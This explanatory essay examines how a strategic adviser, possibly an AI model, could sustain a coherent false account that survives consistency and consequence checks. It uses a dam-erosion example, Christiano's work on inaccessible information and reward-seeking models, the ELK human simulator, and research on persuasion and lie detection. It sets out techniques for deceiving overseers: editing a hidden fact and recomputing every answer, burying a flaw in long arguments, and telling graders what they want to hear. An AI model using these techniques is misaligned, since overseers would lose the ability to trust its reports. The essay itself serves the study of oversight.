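# Coherent deception that survives consistency and consequence checks

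## What are consistency checks and consequence checks, and how could a lie pass both?

Consistency checks and consequence checks are two ways to test advice that its recipient cannot verify directly. A consistency check tests whether an adviser's claims agree with one another and with known facts. A consequence check tests whether later observations match what a claim predicts. Auditors and detectives have long used both, and researchers who study deception by AI systems now use them too.

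Consistency checks and consequence checks matter most when the overseer, the person or institution that receives the advice, checks what it can, and acts, is dealing with a strategic adviser. A strategic adviser is an AI or a person who knows more than the overseer and chooses reports for their effect on the overseer's decisions. An overseer who could settle every claim alone would hardly need the adviser, but ignoring the claims it can't settle wouldn't work either. In *Inaccessible Information*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) imagined a company that makes every decision by running trials on numbers it can easily measure. Such a company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its own code. The overseer therefore needs the adviser's knowledge and has to test it indirectly.

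### Lies, and how each check catches one

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* faults the dictionary definition, a false statement made with intent to deceive, partly because someone who says what he believes to be false has still lied even if the statement happens to be true. James Mahon, who wrote the entry, defines lying in Live Science's *The Truth About Lying* as making a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the audience to believe is true. On the encyclopedia's account, people can deceive by omission but cannot lie that way.

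*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects, to try to avoid the question of whether an AI model believes or intends anything. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that conflicts with the signaler's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the signaler. Deception is sustained when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs at odds with reality, to the signaler's benefit. Someone still has to say what the signaler believes, but the definition does separate deception from the ordinary errors of AI models, which bring the model no advantage.

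A consistency check can show that at least one of several answers is wrong, even when the checker can't tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) presents this as a general method for testing AI models. The tester asks a model questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break the relation. The method suits evaluations of chess positions and forecasts of future events, where nobody can mark a single answer as right or wrong. For example, if a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a bridge will close within five years and a 20% chance that it will close within ten, at least one forecast must be wrong, because any closure within five years is also a closure within ten.

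A single contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Finding no contradictions shows much less, because the tester has tried only some of the possible questions, and answers can all agree with each other and still be false.

A consequence check instead compares what a claim predicts with what happens. Suppose a roofer says he has sealed the leak above the bedroom. The owner can't see under the tiles, but the claim predicts that the ceiling will stay dry in the next storm. If the ceiling drips, and the water isn't coming from a second hole, the claim was false. A claim resolves when an observation shows whether it was true, so this one resolves when the storm comes. Until then, a sealed roof and an unsealed one look the same from the bedroom.

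Both checks detect false claims, but not whether the speaker meant to deceive. An employee who gives the wrong dates may have mixed them up, so an overseer who catches a false claim still has to work out whether it was a lie.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano's essay is about how far an overseer can see, even with a good AI model to help. He calls information accessible if people can get it by either of two mechanisms. The simpler one is direct checking, in which a person tests a claim using other accessible information. How checkable a claim is varies by degree, but for simplicity Christiano asks only whether someone could test it even once while training the model.

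His other mechanism is transfer. People train a model on answers they can check, and the simplest model that gets those right may also get other answers right. For example, a model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month. Information is accessible if people can reach it by applying the two mechanisms repeatedly, and inaccessible otherwise.

His example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak, and experiments can check, at least statistically, what she would say under conditions people can create. To predict her well, the model may have built up a detailed picture of what she is thinking. Yet nobody can check a claim about her thoughts directly, and training on predictions of her speech probably won't transfer to describing her thoughts, because predicting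 her words doesn't require the additional ability to turn that picture into a readable description. Her thoughts are therefore inaccessible, unlike her future words, even though the model may hold most of the information needed to describe them.

Transfer is the weaker half of the definition. Christiano calls it "kind of dicey" and says he doesn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible. He requires the transferred answer to be correct, so a model's report that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms would not make Neptune's weight accessible. One reader of the essay objected that a person who receives a correct answer by transfer often can't tell it from an incorrect one. The objection seems sound, because the model might instead have learned what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to answer each question with whatever will score best with the checker. Information can therefore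 be accessible without being safe to rely on.

### The dam

Suppose a water authority owns an old earth dam above a town. Water seeping beneath the dam is slowly eroding the foundation by carrying off fine soil. The authority's adviser, who could be a consulting engineer or an AI model, has worked this out from survey data that nobody on the staff can interpret. The adviser tells the authority that the foundation is sound. A repair would mean draining the reservoir, and the adviser benefits if it stays full.

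Along with that assurance, the adviser gives monthly predictions for the gauges that measure water pressure in the ground under the dam. The authority compares each prediction with the reading. The adviser also claims that the dam will stand for thirty years, and supplies a 5,000-step engineering case that runs from soil tests to that conclusion.

The authority can check the gauge readings directly, but not the state of the whole foundation, because it can drill a few holes but can't dig up the ground under a full reservoir. It also can't check the thirty-year claim before it has to decide about the repair. It could only hope that an adviser who is right about the coming months is also right, and candid, about the coming decades, which is the sort of transfer Christiano was unsure about.

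The lie could pass both checks if the adviser keeps up a coherent false account, meaning a false description of the world that contradicts neither itself nor anything observed so far. Erosion is raising the pressure at several gauges. The adviser knows this and can predict the rise closely, but attributes it to a hillside spring fed by several wet winters. When the authority asks how much water the spring carries, the adviser gives a figure that fits the rainfall and the readings. The predictions come true month after month because the adviser calculates them from the erosion, but the authority takes them as evidence of the spring. The consequence check has measured how well the adviser understands the gauges, but not whether the predictions came from the explanation the adviser gave.

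An adviser who would rather not maintain a story about a spring can instead lie about things whose consequences come too late or too rarely for the checks to catch. A promise made in 2026 that the dam will stand for thirty years can't be confirmed until 2056. By then the authority will have checked 360 monthly predictions, all of which could have been honest. The promise could be proved false sooner, but only by the collapse that the authority wanted to prevent. Even that may not happen within the thirty years. Suppose the weakened foundation would give way only in a flood so large that it has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of thirty years without such a flood is 0.99^30, or about 74%. In that case the dam would still be standing in 2056, and the adviser's record would look perfect despite thirty years of lying about the foundation.

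The adviser could also hide the lie in the engineering case, which is too long to verify. If a staff engineer needs an hour for each of its 5,000 steps, reading it takes close to three years of full-time work, and the authority has to decide about the repair this spring. Looking for contradictions is no quicker, because the steps form about 12.5 million pairs and some contradictions appear only among three or more steps. Most steps have no consequence that a gauge would register. A single false step may be enough to support the conclusion, and reading that step may not reveal the fault. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it has a flaw that neither its author nor an equally able critic can locate.

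The adviser can use more than one of these at once. Its true gauge predictions earn trust, and it can cite the spring to explain away anything that looks odd in them. If someone at the authority asks why good readings this year are evidence about 2056, the adviser can point to the 5,000 steps. An overseer who questions one part of the advice may be referred to another part that is harder to check.

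### Efficient computation, hard problems and short certificates

More engineers would read the 5,000 steps faster. Other tasks grow so fast that adding staff or computers barely helps. Computer scientists have terms for this difference, and factoring a large number illustrates all of them.

A computation is efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Multiplication by the method taught in school is efficient. The size is the number of digits, and the power is two, so doubling the number of digits in both numbers makes about four times the work.

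Factoring undoes the multiplication by starting from a number such as 8,051 and finding the two primes (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide) that multiply to give it. The obvious method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to the square root, which is just under 90. Every two digits added to the number make the list of candidates about ten times as long, so the work grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. Mathematicians have far better methods, but nobody has published an efficient one for ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that Shor's algorithm would factor numbers efficiently on a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

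A hard problem is one that no efficient computation solves. Factoring is the usual example, though nobody has proved it is hard. Much of the evidence is that able people have tried for decades without finding an efficient method, and that evidence can change. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found an efficient method for factoring, and The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the schemes and are not publishing the methods.

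The answer to the small puzzle is 83 and 97. Readers can confirm those numbers in under a minute, even if they would not have cared to search for them. This makes the numbers a short certificate, which is a brief piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm a fact quickly, however hard it was to find. The same is true when the search is enormous. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that had stood unfactored since 1991. Lu said almost nothing credible about how he had found it. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out, anyone could still confirm the result with a single division.

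Later that month Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two 135-digit prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which he had factored with Anthropic's model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 years of processor time on graphics chips, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Anyone can check the result without trusting Weis or Claude by multiplying the two primes together, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

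The water authority would want a short certificate like that. If the foundation were eroding, an honest adviser might be able to provide one by naming a spot and depth where drilling would hit a cavity. Finding the spot may have taken months of analysis, but a drilling crew could confirm it in a day or so. It is harder to certify that the foundation is sound, because a clean sample clears only the patch of ground it came from. An honest adviser with a sound dam might therefore have no short certificate either, and might present the same 5,000 steps.

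## How can a false account of the world fit everything that has been checked?

An adviser with an accurate model of the world can build a coherent false account by editing that model. It changes a fact the overseer can't observe and recomputes every answer that depends on that fact, but leaves alone whatever the overseer will soon be able to observe. Its answers agree with one another because they all come from the same edited model.

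### Altering one fact about the dam

Suppose the adviser's model of the dam links the state of the foundation to the pressure at the gauges and to the largest flood the dam could survive. Over the past year, erosion has raised the reading at one gauge from 12.00 to 12.24 metres of water, or two centimetres a month, and the adviser expects 12.26 next month.

The adviser changes "eroding" to "intact" and runs the model again. The edited model predicts a steady gauge reading, which the next reading would contradict. The adviser therefore needs the spring as another hidden cause of the rising pressure. It places the spring underground, works backwards from the rise of two centimetres a month, and gets a flow of about 40 litres a minute. With the spring in the model, the gauge predictions return to what they were, and the adviser recomputes the rest.

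| Question | Answer from the accurate model | Answer from the edited model | When the authority could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the gauge read next month? | 12.26 metres | 12.26 metres | Next month |
| Why is it rising? | Water is washing soil out of the foundation | A spring is feeding in water from the hillside | Only if a drill happens to hit a cavity |
| How much water does the spring carry? | There is no spring | About 40 litres a minute | Only by excavating the hillside |
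| Would a dry year stop the rise? | No | No, the hillside takes several years to drain | After several dry years |
| Would the dam survive a 1-in-100-year flood? | No | Yes | When the flood comes |

A spring that dried up in its first dry summer would let the gauge level off, which the real gauge wouldn't do. In the answer about the dry year, the adviser avoids this mismatch by describing a hillside that drains slowly.

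How far the readings can undo the lie depends on how closely the two accounts agree about them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, has the authority multiply its odds after each reading:

new odds of "sound" = old odds × (probability of the reading if sound ÷ probability of the reading if eroding)

Suppose the authority starts with odds of 9 to 1 for "sound", a belief of 90%. If both accounts predict identical readings, the likelihood ratio is 1 every month, so the authority's belief is still 90% after a hundred years.

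If the adviser's edit is slightly off, so that each reading favours the truth by a factor of 1.01 on average, ten years of monthly readings shift the odds by 1.01^120, or about 3.3. The authority's odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, so its belief falls only from 90% to about 73%. Reaching even odds would take 221 readings, or more than 18 years. If the readings follow a bell curve, a factor of 1.01 corresponds to a mismatch of about a seventh of the standard deviation, which is about seven millimetres on a gauge with a standard deviation of five centimetres.

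Even this calculation overstates what the authority can do, because it requires knowing what to expect if there were erosion. At this dam, only the adviser can work that out. Staff who had never thought of erosion would just see predictions that were a few millimetres out.

### M, M* and BAD

The adviser at the dam had a reason to lie. Christiano argued in his essay on inaccessible information that training could produce an AI model that behaves much like the adviser, even if nobody wanted one.

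He compared three models. M reports only facts that people can check. It can predict what Alice will say next, but it cannot give a useful answer about whether she is actually happy. M*, the model the trainers want, uses everything M infers about Alice and adds some machinery for truthfully explaining what she is thinking and feeling.

If the trainers reward only correct answers to checkable questions, they won't get M* instead of M, because M does just as well on those questions and is simpler. Suppose they also reward answers about Alice's thoughts for being plausible and consistent. That rules out M, which can neither describe her thoughts nor make up a believable story about them.

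BAD is Christiano's name for a model that follows the instrumental policy of giving whichever answer will score best. Such a model passes the checks. When asked whether Alice is happy, it in effect answers a different question, which is what reply its trainer would most like to hear. That question can be checked, because the trainers produce a score every time they grade an answer. A model that can predict Alice can probably learn to predict the people grading it.

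BAD answers checkable questions truthfully because the true answer scores best. On other questions, it gives whatever answer the trainers find most convincing. If they always find the truth most convincing, BAD and M* get the same score, so training doesn't favor M*. If the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to them, BAD scores better. Tightening the scoring rule doesn't help much, because BAD gives whatever answer scores best under the rule in use. BAD may also be the simpler model, since it only has to make the substitution, while M* needs new machinery to put its picture of Alice into words.

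Christiano admitted that a weak model wouldn't understand its trainers well enough to do well as BAD, though he expected that handicap to disappear by the time models reach about human level. He also admitted that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, and that people aren't especially good at lying.

He gave too little attention to the complication from consistency checks. Once the trainers compare answers, the best reply to one question depends on the replies to others, including questions nobody has asked yet, so BAD can no longer choose the most pleasing reply to each question separately. Like the adviser at the dam, it could instead settle on one invented state, in this case of Alice's mind, and compute every answer from that.

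None of this shows that training would produce BAD. Christiano concluded that if the trainers do everything right, BAD and M* do equally well, and the trainers may have little control over which they get. He thought most possible remedies looked brittle, but was somewhat more hopeful about using the model from one stage of training to help check the next. One reader took the essay as a general case against judging a model by its inputs and outputs alone, which seems to me an accurate description of where the argument applies.

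### A reporter that answers as an observer would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The model could hardly forecast that picture correctly without having predicted that someone would tamper with the camera, so people would like to ask it what would really happen.

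To do that, they add a reporter, a component that draws on the prediction model's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers. Two quite different reporters would answer these cases correctly.

The direct translator converts the model's picture of the vault into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The human simulator looks only at the video and the list of actions, and reports what a person who saw them would conclude. In the simple cases the person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator reports the theft and the simulator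 reports that the diamond is safe.

If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than a truthful reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes. It also doesn't need to invent a consistent false account of the world, because its answers are as coherent as the beliefs of the person it imitates. At the dam, the simulator would call the foundation sound because an engineer who had seen the gauges and heard about the spring would think so.

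More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favoured adding them but didn't want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might fool every sensor at once, and they thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

The vault is a thought experiment that assumes the model reasons by calculating probabilities across a network of linked variables. Christiano and colleagues accepted that real models would be messier, but they were looking for any plausible case in which the training could fail, so one example was enough. The example doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator, and they found it plausible at first sight that a model would more naturally learn direct translation.

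### Why an audience might prefer the false account

So far the overseer has had no way to tell the true account from the false one. An audience that hears both can also prefer the false one, because it fits the known facts better.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, studied persuaders who can't hide or change the data and can only offer an explanation of it. The audience adopts whichever explanation it has heard that makes the data most probable. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's 2019 working paper, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. The investor believes, correctly, that the same chance of success, θ, applied to all five, and treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. The probability of this exact record is then

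∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%

and the forecast for the sixth start-up is 4/7, or about 57%.

A persuader who wants the investment claims that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three start-ups matter. On this account the two periods have separate chances of success, and the probability of the record is

∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%

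The false explanation fits five times as well as the true one. The investor adopts it, and the forecast rises to 4/5, or 80%.

The persuader gained by choosing where to split the record after seeing it. Random data offer many convenient places to split, so persuaders have the most room to persuade in settings such as financial markets, and a longer record can give them more. But the better an explanation fits the data, the less it can change the audience's beliefs, because people learn little from data that the explanation makes unsurprising. For example, nobody can use a single successful free throw to convince people that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

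This result depends heavily on the investor having no prior opinion about which explanations are likely. An investor who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a constant chance of success would end at 9 to 5, still giving the true explanation a 64% probability. The investor also doesn't allow for the persuader's motives or for the persuader having seen the record first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that their main results held, at least in direction, when the audience was warier of biased persuaders or averaged over explanations.

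Demanding more coherence can leave the audience worse off. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) models a decision-maker who accepts a way of interpreting future news only if it doesn't distort the overall probabilities of the news. In this model, both the persuader and the decision-maker could do better if the persuader could offer a different interpretation for each piece of news, even when those interpretations weren't consistent with each other.

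### The investment experiment

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the fit rule on people they recruited online. Each investor saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company and had to estimate its current chance of success. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in that time, and that the chance of success was constant under each one. An adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success under the old chief executive and the chance under the new one. Only the last number affected anyone's pay, and the other two served as the explanation.

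Barron and Fries paid investors for accuracy. They paid a third of the advisers for making investors accurate, a third for making them optimistic and a third for making them pessimistic. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had. In one version the advisers knew the true numbers, and in another they knew only what the investors knew. Each version had 180 advisers and 180 investors.

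When advisers knew the truth, the optimists raised investors' estimates by 5.1 percentage points compared with advisers paid for accuracy, and the pessimists lowered them by 6.4. When advisers knew nothing extra, and investors knew this, the shifts were still about 4.0 and 5.6 points. Advisers also adjusted their explanations to suit their claims. Those who exaggerated the new chief executive's chances tended to understate the old one's, which made the exaggeration fit the record better.

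The investors whose advisers knew nothing extra then played five more rounds, in which each also received an account from a computer program. In the first, the program always sent the true numbers. Investors chose the human adviser's account over the true one 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A third of those advisers were paid for accuracy, so the 49% doesn't measure how often liars succeed. In the later rounds, the program's claim about the new chief executive stayed true while Barron and Fries varied how well its explanation fitted the record. When the explanation fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account. Since only the explanation had changed, this is good evidence that fit itself persuades people.

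Barron and Fries tested three ways to protect investors from biased advisers, but none changed the investors' average error, about 15 points without protection, by as much as one point. They told some investors how their adviser was paid, asked others to interpret the record before hearing any advice, and for a third group hid the record from the advisers so that they couldn't tailor their stories to it. Revealing the adviser's pay made investors more suspicious, and it helped more when the adviser had lied than when the adviser had told the truth. But about 30% of biased advisers' accounts were truthful, and suspicion of those may have cancelled the benefit.

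The shifts in belief were modest. Investors got no feedback until the end, so they could never run a consequence check, and they couldn't ask questions. The experiment is better evidence about how people judge a finished story than about how long a lie would last under questioning.

### When coherence is evidence of truth

People treat a coherent story as more likely to be true, and sometimes they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes an old objection to relying on coherence alone: for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that contradicts it. The eroding dam and the sound dam with a spring are one such pair. Something besides coherence must therefore explain why it is sometimes evidence of truth, and philosophers have looked for that explanation in how the claims were gathered.

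Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, argued that sources must be independent and partially reliable for the agreement between their reports to be good evidence. In their example of a murder case, one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but they are weak evidence if the witnesses agreed on the story beforehand, or if two of them inferred their parts from the jacket.

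Sources are independent if each report depends only on the fact it is about. Someone who already knows whether that fact is true can't predict the report any better by learning what the other sources said. A source is partially reliable if it sometimes reports falsehoods but is more likely to report a claim when the claim is true than when it is false.

Erik Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proved that agreement between independent reports isn't enough by itself to support a claim. If neither of two independent reports changes the claim's probability on its own, the two together don't change it either, because each multiplies the odds by 1. But if each report supports the claim even slightly, their agreement supports it more than either does alone.

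Suppose the authority thinks there is a 10% chance that the spring exists. It sends ten hydrologists to look separately, and each is twice as likely to report a spring if there is one than if there isn't. If all ten report it, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and the authority can be 99% sure. Now suppose that a single adviser instead answers ten questions about the spring, such as its flow, depth and source. The first answer might double the odds to 2:9. The other nine add nothing, because an adviser committed to saying the spring exists would answer them the same way whether or not it did. The authority should be only 18% sure, however well the ten answers agree. Putting the questions to ten copies of the same AI model wouldn't help if all ten would settle on the same story.

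A strategic adviser also fits the reliability condition poorly. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the listener knows how often a source reports truths and falsehoods. They point out that a consistent liar is then very informative, since the listener can believe the opposite. But the adviser at the dam is accurate about the gauges and false about the foundation, and the authority doesn't know which of its answers to disbelieve.

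Bovens and Hartmann, and Olsson by a different proof, showed that even with good witnesses, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable one, other things being equal. Some philosophers dispute the proofs' assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites computer simulations in which, for almost all the established measures, greater coherence went with greater probability in most cases. But those results concern independent sources, so they give the authority little reason to trust a single adviser's coherent story.

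### What it costs to keep up the lie

An intuitive objection is that true statements can't contradict one another, so an honest adviser is consistent without effort, while a liar has to remember every invention and make each new answer fit with it. Questionnaires that catch liars rely on this difference.

Recomputing from an altered fact removes much of the burden, because the adviser only has to remember the changes it made to the model, not its old answers. Each new answer then takes about as much work as an honest one, plus a check on whether the authority will be able to observe the result. Honesty also takes some work for an AI model, since M* needs machinery to turn what it has worked out into words, and BAD may need less.

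The objection is stronger when a hidden fact leaves many traces. Erosion carries soil, so the water at the foot of the dam may turn cloudy, while the edited model predicts clear water. The adviser can blame a muddy ditch nearby, but a ditch should run clear in dry weather. If the water is still cloudy then, the adviser needs another explanation.

None of these explanations contradicts the others, so the account still passes a consistency check, but it becomes less probable. Suppose the authority makes three separate observations that erosion would almost certainly produce, but that each have only a one in three chance if the dam is sound. The odds that the dam is sound fall from 9:1 to 9:27, so the authority's belief that it is sound should drop from 90% to 25%. Recomputing keeps the lie consistent but doesn't make the coincidences any more likely. An authority that has never considered erosion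 may not notice the problem, since each coincidence comes with an explanation.

The adviser can reduce this burden by lying about facts that leave few traces, and some false models might pass every test that an overseer has the computing power to run. For an ordinary physical structure like the dam, the adviser also has to guess what the authority will measure next. If the authority puts a new gauge where the edited model has never had to match a reading, the model's prediction could be off by far more than seven millimetres.

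## Can asking more questions expose a capable liar?

Asking a question costs much less than installing a new gauge, so an overseer who suspects a false account will usually start by asking about it. How well this works depends mostly on what the liar can work out. Glazer and Rubinstein's *Complex Questionnaires* (2014) makes the best case for questioning. It proves that an overseer who can't verify any of the answers can still make lying almost hopeless, provided the liar has a limited grasp of how the answers fit together.

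### The scholars and the books

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, people ask the overseer for something, such as a job. Each person has a profile of characteristics, and the overseer wants to say yes only to people with certain profiles, called acceptable profiles. The overseer gives each person a questionnaire of yes-or-no questions about their profile. The overseer accepts a set of answers only if an honest person with an acceptable profile would give it, so honest people always get the right decision. A liar ignores their own profile and tries to find a set of answers that the overseer accepts.

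The liar doesn't know which sets those are, but it can notice patterns in them. Its rank, d, is the number of answers it can use together to predict another. A liar of rank 0 notices only patterns such as "everyone who gets in says no to question 5". At rank 1, it can also notice, for example, that everyone who gets in and says no to question 1 says yes to question 3. At rank 2, it can use two answers to predict a third. Once it has found every pattern within its rank, it picks at random from the sets of answers that fit them all.

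Suppose the overseer wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, a liar of rank 1 soon sees that in every acceptable set of answers, a no to one field comes with a yes to the other two. Following that pattern is enough to meet the requirement, so the liar always passes.

The overseer could instead ask about three books. In the example, a scholar knows *Sex and Reason* only if interested in both law and economics, *The Book Club Murder* only if interested in law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?* only if interested in economics and history. Someone with exactly two of the interests knows one book, and someone with all three knows every book. An acceptable set of answers therefore has either one yes or three, and no single answer determines another. A liar of rank 1 finds no pattern and has to guess among eight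 possible sets of answers. Four of them are acceptable, so it passes half the time.

Seven questions do better still. Three of them divide the four acceptable profiles into pairs, in each of the three possible ways, and the other four each single out one profile. The patterns visible at rank 1 narrow 128 possible sets of answers to 12. Only four of the 12 are acceptable, which cuts the liar's chance to a third, and Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no questionnaire can push it lower for this liar. But none of the three questionnaires stops a liar of rank 2:

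| Questionnaire | Rank 0 passes | Rank 1 passes | Rank 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct questions | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three questions about books | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Seven questions | 3% | 33% | 100% |

With only four acceptable profiles, the overseer has little room to hide the rule. But for a liar of any fixed rank, the number of questions the overseer can ask without creating a pattern the liar could notice grows exponentially with the number of acceptable profiles, n. If the overseer asks m such questions, the liar has to guess among 2^m sets of answers, at most n of which are acceptable. With 20 acceptable profiles and 30 questions, a liar of rank 1 would have at best about one chance in 54 million of guessing an acceptable set.

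The choice of questions matters more than the number. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, adding a fourth question to a three-question list raises the liar's chance of success from 3/4 to 4/5, because the new question adds its own patterns.

### A liar who can work out the answers

These results assume that the liar sees patterns in the answers but can't connect the answers to the profiles behind them. Glazer and Rubinstein wrote that if the liar knew every acceptable set of answers, the overseer "would be helpless". They also thought that a liar who could reason back from answers to profiles would probably find a way to pass.

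A liar could pass without much reasoning. A scholar interested only in law who knows what the three books are about might notice that each one joins two fields and guess that the overseer wants breadth. He could then say yes to *Sex and Reason* and no to the others, as a lawyer with an interest in economics would. He would pass without discovering the full rule, because the overseer has committed itself to accepting every honest person with that profile.

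A very capable adviser is close to this position. The adviser at the dam knows that the authority would accept the answers an honest adviser would give about a sound dam, and it can work out those answers from its altered account of the dam. The mathematical guarantee also fails if the liar's rank grows as fast as the problem does, because a liar of rank n − 1 or higher can pass every possible questionnaire.

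Glazer and Rubinstein had earlier studied a liar with a different weakness, who starts from the truth and adjusts it. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, illustrates the model with a business school that wants only students whose preferences don't form a cycle. Candidates state their preference between each pair of three options, a, b and c, and the school publishes the conditions their answers must meet. One candidate prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. This breaks the condition that anyone with the first two preferences must also prefer a to c, so he reverses his last answer and is admitted.

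The school can stop him by adding the odd-looking condition that anyone who prefers a to both b and c must prefer c to b. His patched answers break this condition, and he only ever patches his true answers, so he gives up. Some suitable candidates also break it and have to tell a white lie to get in. Experiments by Glazer and Rubinstein suggested that many people cheat roughly like this, starting from the truth and reversing whichever answer causes trouble. Rubinstein notes that fully rational candidates could all have gamed the test. The adviser at the dam would fix every answer that needed fixing, so an extra condition wouldn't expose the lie.

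### Do liars contradict themselves?

People aren't fully rational, so questioning should work better on them. Police officers and lawyers often treat a change in someone's story as a sign of lying. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* tests this by pooling 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The effect size, g, is the gap in consistency between the average truth-teller and the average liar, measured in standard deviations. The last column below converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

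| What the interviewer compares | g | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Interviewing someone twice and comparing the two stories detects lies barely better than chance. The pooled results were nearly ten times as probable if liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent as if they differed, which is evidence of no difference rather than just a failure to find one. Comparing details within a single statement worked slightly better, but the effect was fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare.

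One explanation is that liars rehearse a story and repeat it, while truth-tellers reconstruct theirs from memory each time, adding and dropping details. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson tested this in 2003 with ten pairs who told the truth about an alibi and ten pairs who made one up. They questioned each person twice. Individual liars were as consistent over time as truth-tellers, and the truth-tellers added more new details. The lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. That last result comes from only twenty pairs, and the pooled studies suggest the opposite, though not conclusively.

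Interviewers can detect lies better by asking questions that liars haven't rehearsed. Pairs who made up a story about having lunch together gave consistent answers when asked what they did at the restaurant, but contradicted each other more than honest pairs when asked who finished eating first. This method relies on the limits of human memory and planning, so it should be much less effective against an adviser that can compute an answer it never prepared.

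The large effect in the table comes from outside evidence, and it was largest when interviewers revealed the evidence late or bit by bit. A thief who doesn't know that his fingerprints were found on a briefcase may deny having touched it. In a mock-theft experiment, police recruits trained to hold evidence back judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for recruits without that training. The water authority could do something similar by drilling a hole, keeping the result secret, and asking the adviser what a drill would find there. This would check the adviser's answers against outside evidence rather than against each other, and it would only work where the authority can drill.

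Nearly all these studies used volunteers, often students, who lied because an experimenter told them to and had little to lose. Real suspects may be worse at lying, or may have prepared longer.

### Forecasting models that contradict themselves

AI models contradict themselves even when they have no reason to lie. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite sometimes didn't add up to 100%. The same research group then asked whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. An overseer would want to know this when judging a forecast for 2056.

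Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten checks and scored violations by how much money a bettor could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The score is the profit the bettor can guarantee. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts p and q, it is

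−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues counted anything from there up as a failure. By that standard OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed this check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting websites.

They tested accuracy on 242 questions from those websites and 1,000 drawn from news articles, all of which had already resolved. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Across forecasters, inconsistency on all ten checks combined correlated with error at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. A second way of scoring violations gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

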